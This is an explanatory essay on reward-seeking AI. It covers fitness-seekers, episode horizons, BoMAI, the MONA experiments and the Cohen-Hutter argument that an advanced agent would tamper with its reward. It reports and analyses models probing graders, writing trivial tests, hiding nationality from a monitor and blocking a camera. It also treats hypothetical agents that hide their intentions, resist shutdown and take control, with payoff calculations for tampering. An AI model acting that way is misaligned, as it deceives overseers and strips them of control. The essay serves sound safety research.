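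A model can sometimes turn a hidden score into one it can read. In up to a third of attempts on some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the o3 versions opened the grading script or ran commands to learn about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A log is less useful to a model that pursues only the score for its current episode, because the final entry appears too late to guide its choices. But earlier entries could help it predict how the grader will score the next attempt.

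A signal maximiser only needs to be able to infer the number. Even AIXI chooses its actions by predicted rewards, because the rewards come after the choice. AIXI later finds out whether its predictions were right, but a language model that never sees its score gets no such correction during the episode.

Which shortcuts would work also depends on which number the system pursues. The delusion box helped Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent only because the agent's reward was among its inputs. A language model that wanted to maximise the number used in the weight update would gain nothing by faking its inputs. It would have to fool the grader or change the number on the training computer.

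### Fitness-seekers

Mallen argues that researchers have paid too much attention to reward in particular. He calls a motive "fit" if the behaviour it produces leads the training process to give that motive more influence. A fitness-seeker is a system that wants, for its own sake, either this influence or something that closely causes it. The central examples in his account for Redwood Research want reward on the current episode, return on the current action, or influence over how the AI behaves once developers deploy it. A system that has merely learned to return the expected answers to faulty tests is not a fitness-seeker, even if the habit earns it reward.

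Mallen claims that, among fitness-seekers, "reward seekers aren't particularly privileged". In the simplified model he wrote with Shlegeris, an action can affect a motive's later influence only by changing the reward. Agents that competently pursued the reward, the resulting influence or anything between them would therefore do equally well in training. He thinks the usual reasons for expecting a system to pursue reward apply just as well to these other goals.

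An agent that wants reward will behave differently from one that wants influence in deployment if developers select models by anything besides reward. Suppose developers offer the highest reward for an action that will lead them to retrain the agent. An agent that wants influence will decline, as a schemer would, so the test does not expose it. Mallen worries that developers who keep removing the models that accept may end up with one that wants influence.

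His list of fitness-seekers also includes:

- a system that above all wants its developers never to notice anything they would want to fix;
- a system that sincerely wants to help its users, but that training has led to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It might behave better if someone convinced it otherwise.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also mentions a possible "wireheader", which wants certain patterns of activity in its own network. Training has tied these patterns to success, much as evolution tied happiness to things that helped our ancestors. The wireheader would behave like a fitness-seeker in most situations, but would accept a machine that gave it the patterns without the success. Of these goals, this is the closest to what the system itself can observe, because the patterns are inside it.

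Mallen is right that good performance in training can't show that reward is the goal. But goals that fit the training equally well need not be equally likely. Mallen finds return on the action somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because of the computation involved. He also finds influence a more natural goal than reward, and he expects real systems to have mixed and blurry motives.

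A fitness-seeker that wants influence in deployment is not a signal maximiser, because nobody records that influence as a number, and the system could lose it while every score looked good. Such a system has a world goal, although through most of training it would act just like one that wanted a high score.

### The button, the video and the wire

A system that learns by reinforcement has to form its goals from its experience, and it may not categorise the world as its designers do. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement-learning agents, discusses this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and in an exchange with a commenter below it. He means agents that keep learning as they act and get nearly all their motives from reinforcement. He thinks today's language models are different, because most of what they do comes from imitating human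 text.

Byrnes's agents have both a reward function and a value function. The reward function gives reward when something happens. The value function is a learned estimate of how good things are, which the agent uses to judge a plan before carrying it out. The outputs of the two functions can differ. For example, many people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried. The brain's reward function would give high reward for taking the drug, but the person decides using the value function, which assigns that plan a low value.

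Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, although this would bring the same reward. In his view, agents come to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward, such as the button press. If the agent did short-circuit the wire, its value function would change and it would want to do it again.

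The commenter asked whether the agent would still ignore the wire if it already knew that buttons are often connected to wires. The commenter suggested that a very dumb agent would enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed, because they look the same as the real thing. A smarter agent would care about the real button, and a slightly smarter one would realise that the wire leads to its own reward. The commenter expected it to be hard to make an agent that stopped at the right level. The commenter thought that humans care about real things because of evolution, which did its learning outside any one person's lifetime, and that designers should likewise not rely on an agent's own reinforcement learning.

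Byrnes replied that the video would soon lose its appeal, because no reward would follow it. He compared this to a depressed woman who puts on jazz she has always liked, finds she doesn't enjoy it, and turns it off. He had assumed that the agent understood the wire, and even that it kept a drawer of similar buttons for its own projects. The agent would use its present values to judge the plan of short-circuiting the wire. The plan would ruin what the agent saw as the best thing in the world, and would also stop the agent from caring about the button.

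Byrnes's answer about the video depends on continued learning. For the coding agent, the equivalent of the video is a fake line in its terminal saying that all the tests passed. During training, a low score would teach the agent that the line is worthless, but low scores could no longer teach it this after developers freeze its weights.

Byrnes's answer about the wire shows that an agent can understand how its reward works without wanting the signal itself. But it assumes that the agent already values the button. In training, every button press also sends a signal down the wire, so the rewards fit either goal, and Byrnes relies on the button being more noticeable. That is plausible for an agent that can see the button and not the wire, but less clear for a language model, which may have read as much about graders and training runs as about the code it is repairing.

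## Episodic and long-horizon signal maximisers

Two signal maximisers can pursue the same number and still behave very differently, because one of them looks further ahead. An episodic signal maximiser cares only about the signal it receives in the current episode. At step t of an episode that ends at step T, it picks whatever it expects to give the highest value of

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A long-horizon signal maximiser doesn't stop at T. It cares about the signal summed over a long or unlimited future, which may run through thousands of later episodes:

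rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

If the future is unlimited, the discount factor γ has to be below 1 to keep the sum of rewards finite. This γ is part of the system's goal. The training algorithm has its own γ, which sets how it assigns credit to actions, and the two can differ.

An episodic system aims to maximise reward only in its current episode, so its target changes with each task. A coding agent of this kind aims for a high score on its twelfth bug while fixing it, then on the thirteenth once it moves on. It would not give up one point now to gain ten on the next task, although a long-horizon system would. Where no such trade is available, the two systems may behave identically.

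### How long tampering takes to pay

Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The system could instead spend six steps trying to take control of its reward, receiving none during those steps. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and every later step then gives a reward of 1. If the attempt fails, the system gets no reward. Over T steps, honest work earns 0.8T, and tampering earns 0.9(T − 6) on average.

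| Steps | Honest work | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 54 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 894.6 |

The break-even point for tampering is 54 steps. An episodic signal maximiser with 10-step episodes therefore works honestly, while a long-horizon one with the same abilities and beliefs tampers if it looks 1,000 steps ahead.

If there is no final step but the system discounts future reward, honest work is worth 0.8 / (1 − γ) and tampering is worth 0.9γ⁶ / (1 − γ). Tampering is worth more when γ⁶ is greater than 8/9, or when γ is above about 0.981. A system with a γ of 0.95 would work honestly, while one with a γ of 0.99 would tamper.

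If the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the break-even point moves from 54 steps to 102. At 0.8 or below, tampering never yields more reward than honest work, however far ahead the system plans. But if a failed attempt only sends the system back to honest work, tampering already yields more at 33 steps. The example also assumes that a system that gains control of its reward keeps that control.

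Short episodes only protect against slow tampering. If taking control needs one unrewarded step instead of six, tampering earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 over ten steps, slightly more than honest work. The coding agent can get eight recorded passes by editing one configuration file, so a short horizon gives it no reason to leave the file alone.

### Where an episode ends

All these sums depend on where the episode ends, and developers can be wrong about that. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise the consequences of its actions.

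To find the incentivised episode, developers have to work out how long after an action its consequences can still affect updates to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens more than six months after an action can influence an update, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long. It may be much shorter.

Developers often choose intuitive episodes that look self-contained, perhaps because the environment resets between them, but training can still give the model a reason to look beyond them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the developers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If the training algorithm credits today's action with some of tomorrow's reward, training will favour giving, and the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

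A gift is harmless, but the same algorithm would also reinforce tampering that took six unrewarded steps at the end of one day and increased the reward throughout the next. Developers who considered each day separately would see only the reward lost during those six steps. They would conclude that the agent had no incentive to tamper, and might not check whether it did.

The basic policy-gradient method avoids this problem if it scores each day separately. A gift from yesterday adds 10 to today's reward whatever the agent does today. In the update, that bonus multiplies ∇ log π(aₜ), which averages to zero over the policy's own choices because their probabilities add up to 1. The bonus therefore makes the updates noisier without pushing them in any direction. Keeping the reward still earns an extra 1, so the agent learns to keep it. With this algorithm, an unexpectedly good day does not, on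 average, reinforce whatever policy led to it. Carlsmith, who describes his understanding of this point as hazy, had wondered whether it might.

Carlsmith points out that the standard transformer design lets training reinforce computation at one token because it helps with later ones. Training can therefore push a language model to prepare for later tokens, even if we call the prediction of each token a separate episode.

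A model can end up wanting things beyond the incentivised episode, even though training directly pushes only for results within it. Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since both goals could earn the same reward in training. Similarly, a model that wants a high score for ever may do as well as one that wants a high score today, provided that nothing it does today can affect tomorrow's score. If it finds a way to raise tomorrow's score by giving up some of today's reward, an algorithm that scores each day separately will push against that behaviour.

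### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an idealised agent that is physically isolated from the outside world until its episode ends. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step, which ends the episode. The room's only door opens after that.

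BoMAI maximises only the reward in its current episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left the room. By then it has received all the reward for that episode, so gaining power outside the room would not increase it. Cohen and colleagues contrast BoMAI with AIXI, which they expect would eventually seek power over the world to secure its reward.

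Cohen and colleagues also sketch a design for the room, in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the setup erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think a large company could afford to build this.

The walls are not enough, because BoMAI acts on its beliefs about where its reward comes from. The computer stores the rewards, so someone could still change them after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues describe them as "set in silicon" rather than in stone. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the stored number, not the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changed the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both beliefs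 fit everything BoMAI has seen.

BoMAI therefore starts with a preference for certain world models. Each model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. During an episode, the program can use only ℓ cells of working memory, although between episodes it has as much as it needs. The model's initial weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A model in which reward depends on events outside the room has to track those events during the episode. If reward depends only on events inside the room, the model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, so it should need fewer cells. If β is ½, each extra cell halves a model's weight, so 20 extra cells reduce it by a factor of about a million.

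Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, the first of which is about BoMAI's ability. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI calls on the mentor less often as it expects to learn less. If BoMAI's initial beliefs give nonzero probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of choosing actions, then with probability 1, any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode compared with the mentor's shrinks to zero over time.

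The second result, about ambition, requires the further assumption that any sufficiently accurate model in which reward depends on BoMAI's effects outside the room uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which reward does not depend on those effects approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The memory assumption is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues have little evidence for it. They found that, in good solutions to ten standard control tasks, larger environments tended to go with wider neural networks. Widths ranged from 8 units for a pendulum with three state variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24, but another walking task with 24 variables needed only 400. The width of a network that performs a task well is also a loose proxy for the memory needed to model the task. Cohen and colleagues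 present the comparison mainly to show that researchers could test the assumption.

Wei Dai won a $120 prize for a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about BoMAI, that concerned simulated aliens. A short program might predict BoMAI's observations accurately by simulating a world whose inhabitants make the predictions. If so, a preference for economical programs might not exclude models containing such worlds, and the inhabitants could have their own reasons to make good predictions for a while and then misleading ones.

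Both theorems concern what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

The operator is also inside the room, where BoMAI's writing can influence them. BoMAI has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a threat is hardly credible, since the operator could simply do nothing after leaving. They consider deception a safe kind of failure that people can fix by trial and error. That seems too optimistic if people act on the answers.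 Cohen and colleagues suggest cancer research as one use for BoMAI, and a convincing but wrong treatment could hurt patients even though BoMAI had no interest in hurting them.

### MONA

BoMAI has a short-sighted goal because its designers write one into it. Developers who train a neural network can only choose what to reinforce. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon of the training algorithm. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates each action by its return Gₜ, which includes later rewards. MONA replaces Gₜ with

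rₜ + Aₜ

Here Aₜ, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. To apply the method, developers cut each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual update. A step lasts until the environment responds, so it can be a whole message or program. The incentivised episode is one step long, but the model can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer approves of each part.

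In the earlier illustration, ordinary training over 1,000 steps would reinforce the first step of tampering, which earns no reward itself, because so much reward tends to follow it. Under MONA, that step earns 0 plus the overseer's approval, while a step of honest work earns 0.8 plus approval. Training favours tampering only if the overseer rates that step more than 0.8 higher than honest work. The overseer can therefore keep training from favouring tampering without recognising the plan, as long as it sees no great merit in an odd-looking step.

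Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram of the training set-up. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current step.

The researchers compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, which another model scored for validity and correctness. It then wrote code and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each method ten times.

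After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. The cheating model earned more reward in training but did worse on good tests it had not written. The starting point was artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

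In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asks Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why their model didn't write trivial tests too, since trivial tests can be correct. Lindner thinks the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the later reward for writing easy tests but doesn't supply a reason to write hard ones, so its success here may have depended on the scoring model's slight preference for thorough tests. Lindner expects human overseers to be similar, because the first steps of a hack usually look strange to them.

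In the second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that the rewarded decision matched nationality every time, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

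Over five runs, the MONA models scored about 0.4. The models with ordinary training scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base the decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the scores of the models with ordinary training fell sharply, but the MONA models' scores barely changed. The monitor made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still encoded nationality in the tone.

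The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it blocked the camera more often. They also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed the habit. MONA can therefore discourage a hack the agent already knows, as well as keep the agent from discovering one.

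These results concern hacks that need more than one step. In the programming experiment, a model could also write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This hack takes a single step, so MONA does not discourage it, and the researchers relied on the length penalty instead. MONA also does not guarantee that a model will have short-sighted goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

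Systems trained with MONA almost always earn less reward than those trained in the ordinary way. In the loan experiment that was desirable, since the extra reward came from discrimination. But MONA would also discourage good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have disapproved, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it.

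How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy as good as that one. If approval reflects what an expert could achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, agents with less accurate approval needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure how much performance MONA loses in realistic work, and in 2025 they advised developers not to use it on then-current systems.

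Trying to improve the approval by checking what happens after each action can bring back the hacks. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to it.

Carlsmith points out that a perfect predictor could produce the same updates as waiting for the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to set approval. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve of a trick they had missed. In the interview, Filan raises a related objection from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who imagines where an action will lead may be wrong about whether the result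 is good. For example, someone might approve the first paragraph of a book because the finished book would sell well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. MONA therefore works best with an overseer who understands the task but doesn't simply predict the score.

### How horizons leak

Many coding agents keep notes that later sessions can read, so one episode can affect the reward in another, as the gift did in Carlsmith's example. This ability does not by itself give the agent a reason to use it. BoMAI remembers all its past episodes and uses them to predict its reward, but still tries to maximise reward only in the current one. If developers score each session separately with the basic policy-gradient method, training gives a note no credit for its effect on later sessions. If they reward notes according to how well later sessions go, those sessions become one incentivised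 episode, and a note that explains how to fool the grader can get credit too.

Incentives can also cross between episodes when developers have tried to prevent it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very simple learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. It receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
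| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now gives ½ more reward than cooperating. But always cooperating averages a reward of 0, while always defecting averages −½. With γ set to 0, each update counted only the immediate reward. A short-sighted learner should defect, and learners trained with the basic policy-gradient method almost always did.

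The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Learners that had recently cooperated tended to have higher rewards when they were compared, so selection favoured them, even though each learner's own updates still ignored the future. More frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

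Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes had the same problem without any selection between learners. It keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that keeps defecting mostly gets −½, because its previous choice was usually to defect as well, while one that keeps cooperating mostly gets 0. The estimates don't separate the effect of the current choice from that of the previous one, so defecting can look no better than cooperating. Carlsmith reprints a similar figure from the paper, which shows two cooperative runs out of five.

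Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the leaks by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent comparisons. The method worked poorly in a simulated news service, where each recommendation could change what users liked and whether they came back. Population-based training made the recommender in this simulation accurate sooner, but also changed its users faster.

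The learners in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so they can hardly be said to have wanted anything, but their behaviour shows that γ = 0 does not by itself determine what a training process favours. Carlsmith describes a larger version in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. If sacrificing earlier games could improve an agent's result in the last one, this selection would favour agents that did so. Researchers who try many training methods and keep the most successful also select in this way, but Carlsmith expects this to have a much weaker effect than the direct updates.

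A system's horizon can also grow after training. The coding agent's training episodes end when it hands in its changes. If developers then put it to work on one large project for several months, with no point at which it hands anything in, a system that wants a high score in "the current episode" might treat the whole deployment as a single episode. In the earlier illustration, it would switch from honest work to tampering once it expected the episode to last more than 54 steps, although its goal had not changed. *Scheming AIs* warns that models that want only reward on the episode may fake good behaviour or even try to escape human control, especially if the episode is long. Developers could divide the work into short pieces and score each one, but this helps only if the system also treats the end of each piece as the end of its episode. A credible promise to change the score later could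 extend the episode again.

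## The argument that a capable signal maximiser would take control of its signal

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of BoMAI's designers, gave it a short horizon because they expected a reward maximiser without one to seek power over the world. In 2022, they and Michael Osborne published the full argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. The argument concerns a very capable agent that has to learn how its actions affect its reward and that plans far ahead to maximise it. They conclude that, under six assumptions, the agent would tamper with its reward and then protect its control over it, and that humanity would probably not survive.

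### The box and the camera

The argument begins with an imaginary box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the designers don't have to worry about rewarding the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

So far, the number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees. Two hypotheses therefore explain the agent's past rewards equally well:

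- **The box hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The camera hypothesis:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

If the agent accepts the box hypothesis, it will try to improve the world, because nothing else raises the number on the box. If it accepts the camera hypothesis, it can do just as well by showing the camera a 1.

As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent can find out which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.8 and the paper has a 1 on it, the agent should get 0.8 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. It gets 1, because the program reads whatever the camera sees. This rules out the box hypothesis, so the agent concentrates on the camera.

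A simple calculation shows why the agent would bother. Suppose the test uses up one step, in which the agent would otherwise have earned 0.8. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then collect 1 per step instead of 0.8 for the next T steps. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

p × 0.2 × T > 0.8, which rearranges to p > 4 / T

An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead should run the test if it gives the camera hypothesis more than a 0.4% chance, while one that looks five steps ahead should run it only if that chance is above 80%. The agent may not need to arrange a test. If dirt on the lens once made a 3 look like an 8, the agent's past rewards already favour the camera hypothesis.

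In the paper's order, the six assumptions are roughly these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
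6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent would run the test and pursue the number the camera records. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it could gain lasting control of that number when people try to stop it.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen supports Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns reward. He thinks many economically valuable tasks are like this.

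Ring and Orseau gave their agents a delusion box, whereas this agent has to discover for itself that its observations can differ from reality. The problem arises even though the box that measures success is perfect, because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process.

### From a piece of paper to lasting control

People would soon notice a piece of paper in front of the camera, and they could turn the agent off. In the interview, the host, Fin, asks why the agent wouldn't do something easier than take over the world, such as alter its own code. Cohen replies that the agent gains little from setting a memory cell to the maximum if the operators shut down the computer the next day. To maximise its reward over a long future, it also has to keep people from intervening.

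Some risk would remain even after that. Cohen imagines that the agent could raise its chance of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, perhaps by building a defence against comets. At one reward per second, a million years contains about 3.2 × 10¹³ rewards, so the extra security is worth about 28 million rewards on average.

People would usually ignore such a small risk because they have other uses for the energy, but this agent has no other use for it. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always spend more energy on protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", and would have reason to build a fortress around the camera. If the agent were capable enough to outcompete people for energy, they would have none left for growing food.

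This step depends heavily on the agent having a long horizon. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, an endless stream of maximal rewards is worth only 100 immediate ones. The same improvement in security is worth 0.00009 of a reward, so the agent wouldn't give up one step's reward to get it.

People might use other AI systems to guard against such an agent. Cohen thinks the agent could win the guards over by offering to secure maximal reward for them too. He sees no reason for them to refuse if they would take control of their own rewards given the chance. But this assumes that the guards are long-horizon signal maximisers and that they trust the offer. An episodic guard that could get maximal reward in its current episode by reporting the plan would have no reason to accept a promise of later reward.

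### A motive before the opportunity

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the prospect of tampering could affect an agent's behaviour long before the agent is able to tamper. The paper compares the agent to a bear cub trained to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is a grown grizzly, it realises that it can take the fish, and it no longer has any reason to do tricks.

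For an AI system, the equivalent of taking the fish is writing a high number into the memory location that stores its reward. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that understood reinforcement learning would realise that all its past successes had put a high number there, even if it had never tampered with its reward. They also expect a trained agent to keep pursuing the rewards it anticipates, even if none arrive after deployment. Their version of the argument can therefore apply to a system that cannot run the test with the piece of paper.

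Tampering might also bring reward far more often than doing tasks does. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each task and completes one task an hour. If it could write a 1 into memory every second, it would earn 3,600 an hour. Even a 1% chance of gaining that ability later would be worth an average of 36 an hour from then on.

The agent would know that its operators might shut it down if they discovered the tampering. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect it to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then it would try to stay in operation, acquire power and hide its intentions. It might work for ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. Its operators would see the same good behaviour they would see from a schemer.

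A long-horizon signal maximiser would have some reason to avoid being shut down even if it could never tamper, because a shutdown would also end the rewards it earns without tampering. The prospect of tampering strengthens that reason by giving it more reward to lose, and also gives it a reason to conceal its intention to tamper. An episodic signal maximiser wouldn't have these motives unless it could tamper early enough to benefit within the episode.

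Bengio and colleagues call tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. That may be true of an agent that wants the number stored in memory. But an agent can understand how that number shaped it without wanting the number, as Byrnes argued about the button and the wire.

### Where the argument could fail

Assumption 3 is doubtful for agents that do narrow work. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only played chess would probably settle on the intended hypothesis, that reward comes from winning. That hypothesis is much simpler than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games and records the results. If the agent weights hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does, 20 extra bits of description make the more complicated one about a million times less likely at the start. In the earlier calculation, a test would then be worthwhile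 only if the agent looked more than four million steps ahead.

A general-purpose agent has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. If it takes only three extra bits to describe, the odds against it are 8 to 1, and the test is worthwhile for an agent that looks more than 36 steps ahead.

Luca, the podcast's other host, asks whether designers could cover the camera themselves a few times in training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some way to signal this, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, but it fits all the evidence. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add enough complications to make the agent dismiss this hypothesis, and he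 would like researchers to investigate.

Designers could instead try to make experiments risky for the agent, so that Assumption 4 fails. If people watch the camera closely and shut down any agent that interferes with it, even a short test could lead to shutdown. Cohen still expects a brilliant agent to find a low-risk test, perhaps by briefly altering a single reading. He also expects it to avoid visible tampering until people can no longer stop it.

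This makes the argument hard to check with weaker agents. In the interview, Cohen doubts that the reasoning applies to agents too weak to take over, because people would turn such agents off if they did anything that looked bad.

An agent that no longer receives rewards can't test the hypotheses at all. Cohen expects a capable one to hedge. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to raising the number on the box. If it succeeded at both, the world would be very good, and the camera would be heavily guarded. This outcome depends on the box being perfect.

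Capping each reward would not make the agent settle for a modest level of reward. In the box example, no reward can exceed 1, but the agent still gains by making each future 1 more certain. An agent that stopped trying once it was 99% sure of its reward would not need a comet defence. However, designers would have to build in that stopping point, and the agent might still tamper if honest work left it only 80% sure.

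Cohen suggests that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward would become wary of doing anything new, such as taking apart its own computer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this caution in a design for an idealised agent. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that a novel scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might lead to a very large loss.

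Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn it 1 per step, but with probability q it would earn −L per step instead. The scheme is worthwhile only when

(1 − q) − qL > 0.9, which rearranges to q < 0.1 / (1 + L)

If L is 0, the agent will try the scheme once it is more than 90% sure that it will work. If L is 99, it has to be more than 99.9% sure.

The agent also has one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward, averaged over the discounted future, falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over for periods that start at random, so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of such a period starting at a given step falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

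Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if a simple enough program can recognise a kind of event, a mentor will always trigger that event before the agent's own reward-maximising policy does. If covering the camera is simple enough to recognise, the agent won't be the first to do it. The proof gives no protection against an event that takes a long program to recognise, or one that a careless mentor has already caused. As with AIXI, no computer could run the agent exactly.

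Still, this agent maximises expected reward at nearly every step, and it avoids the test because it expects the test to reduce its reward. A capable signal maximiser therefore doesn't have to tamper, although designers would have to make a special effort to build one that doesn't. Cohen says the same of his earlier agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible. He designed that agent to violate Assumption 2, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

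A more basic objection is that the agent may not be a signal maximiser at all, as Turner's work suggests. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He also argues that to learn what to do in an unfamiliar video game, the agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process, so the agent can interfere with it. In his view, an agent's deeper motive makes no difference as long as it is trying to maximise reward.

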